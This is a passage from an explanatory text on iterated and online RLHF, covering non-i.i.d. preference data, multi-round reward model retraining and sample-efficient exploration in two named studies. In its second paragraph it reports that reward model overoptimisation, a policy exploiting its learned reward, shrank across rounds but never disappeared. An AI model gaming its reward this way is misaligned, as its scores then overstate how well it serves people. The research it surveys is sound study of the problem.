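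Developers usually penalise the policy for moving far from its starting point, and they can also collect new comparisons during training. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) contrasts this continued collection with a fixed dataset, in which every pair of answers comes independently from the starting policy. When collection continues, the policy that writes the next pair depends on all the earlier labels, so the comparisons are no longer i.i.d. The log-likelihood can still be written as a sum over comparisons, as it was for the steps of a single trajectory, if each new judgement follows the Bradley–Terry model given its own pair and everything before it.

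Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, a large reward model compared the answers in place of human labelers, and the researchers trained a new, smaller reward model and then a new policy. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains shrank after three rounds. Keeping the comparisons from all rounds, as DAgger keeps its earlier labels, worked much better than using only the latest ones.

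By the fourth round, the combined dataset was four times as large as the latest round's dataset, so its advantage may come partly from size. To measure the value of fresh comparisons, Wolf and colleagues would also need a reward model trained on the same number of comparisons from the first policy alone.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind at Google DeepMind in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a nine-billion-parameter language model on up to 200,000 choices between pairs of answers. The offline method took all the answers from the starting model. A periodic method switched to a newly trained model after every 25,600 choices, and an online method updated the model after every 64. Both did much better than the offline method with the same number of choices. The periodic method gives clearer evidence that fresh comparisons help, because it otherwise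 trains in much the same way as the offline method.

The best method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline result for 200,000. Fresh comparisons alone do not explain this tenfold saving, because the method also used 100 small networks to find the pair of answers whose outcome was most uncertain and changed the update rule to stop performance from collapsing during training. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate to a thousandfold saving at a million choices.

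A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro made all the choices and also computed the final win rates. The experiment therefore shows how efficiently each method learned one fixed set of preferences. Human raters may disagree with one another or change their standards as the answers improve. New comparisons would then differ from old ones in the raters and their standards, as well as in the policy that generated the answers.
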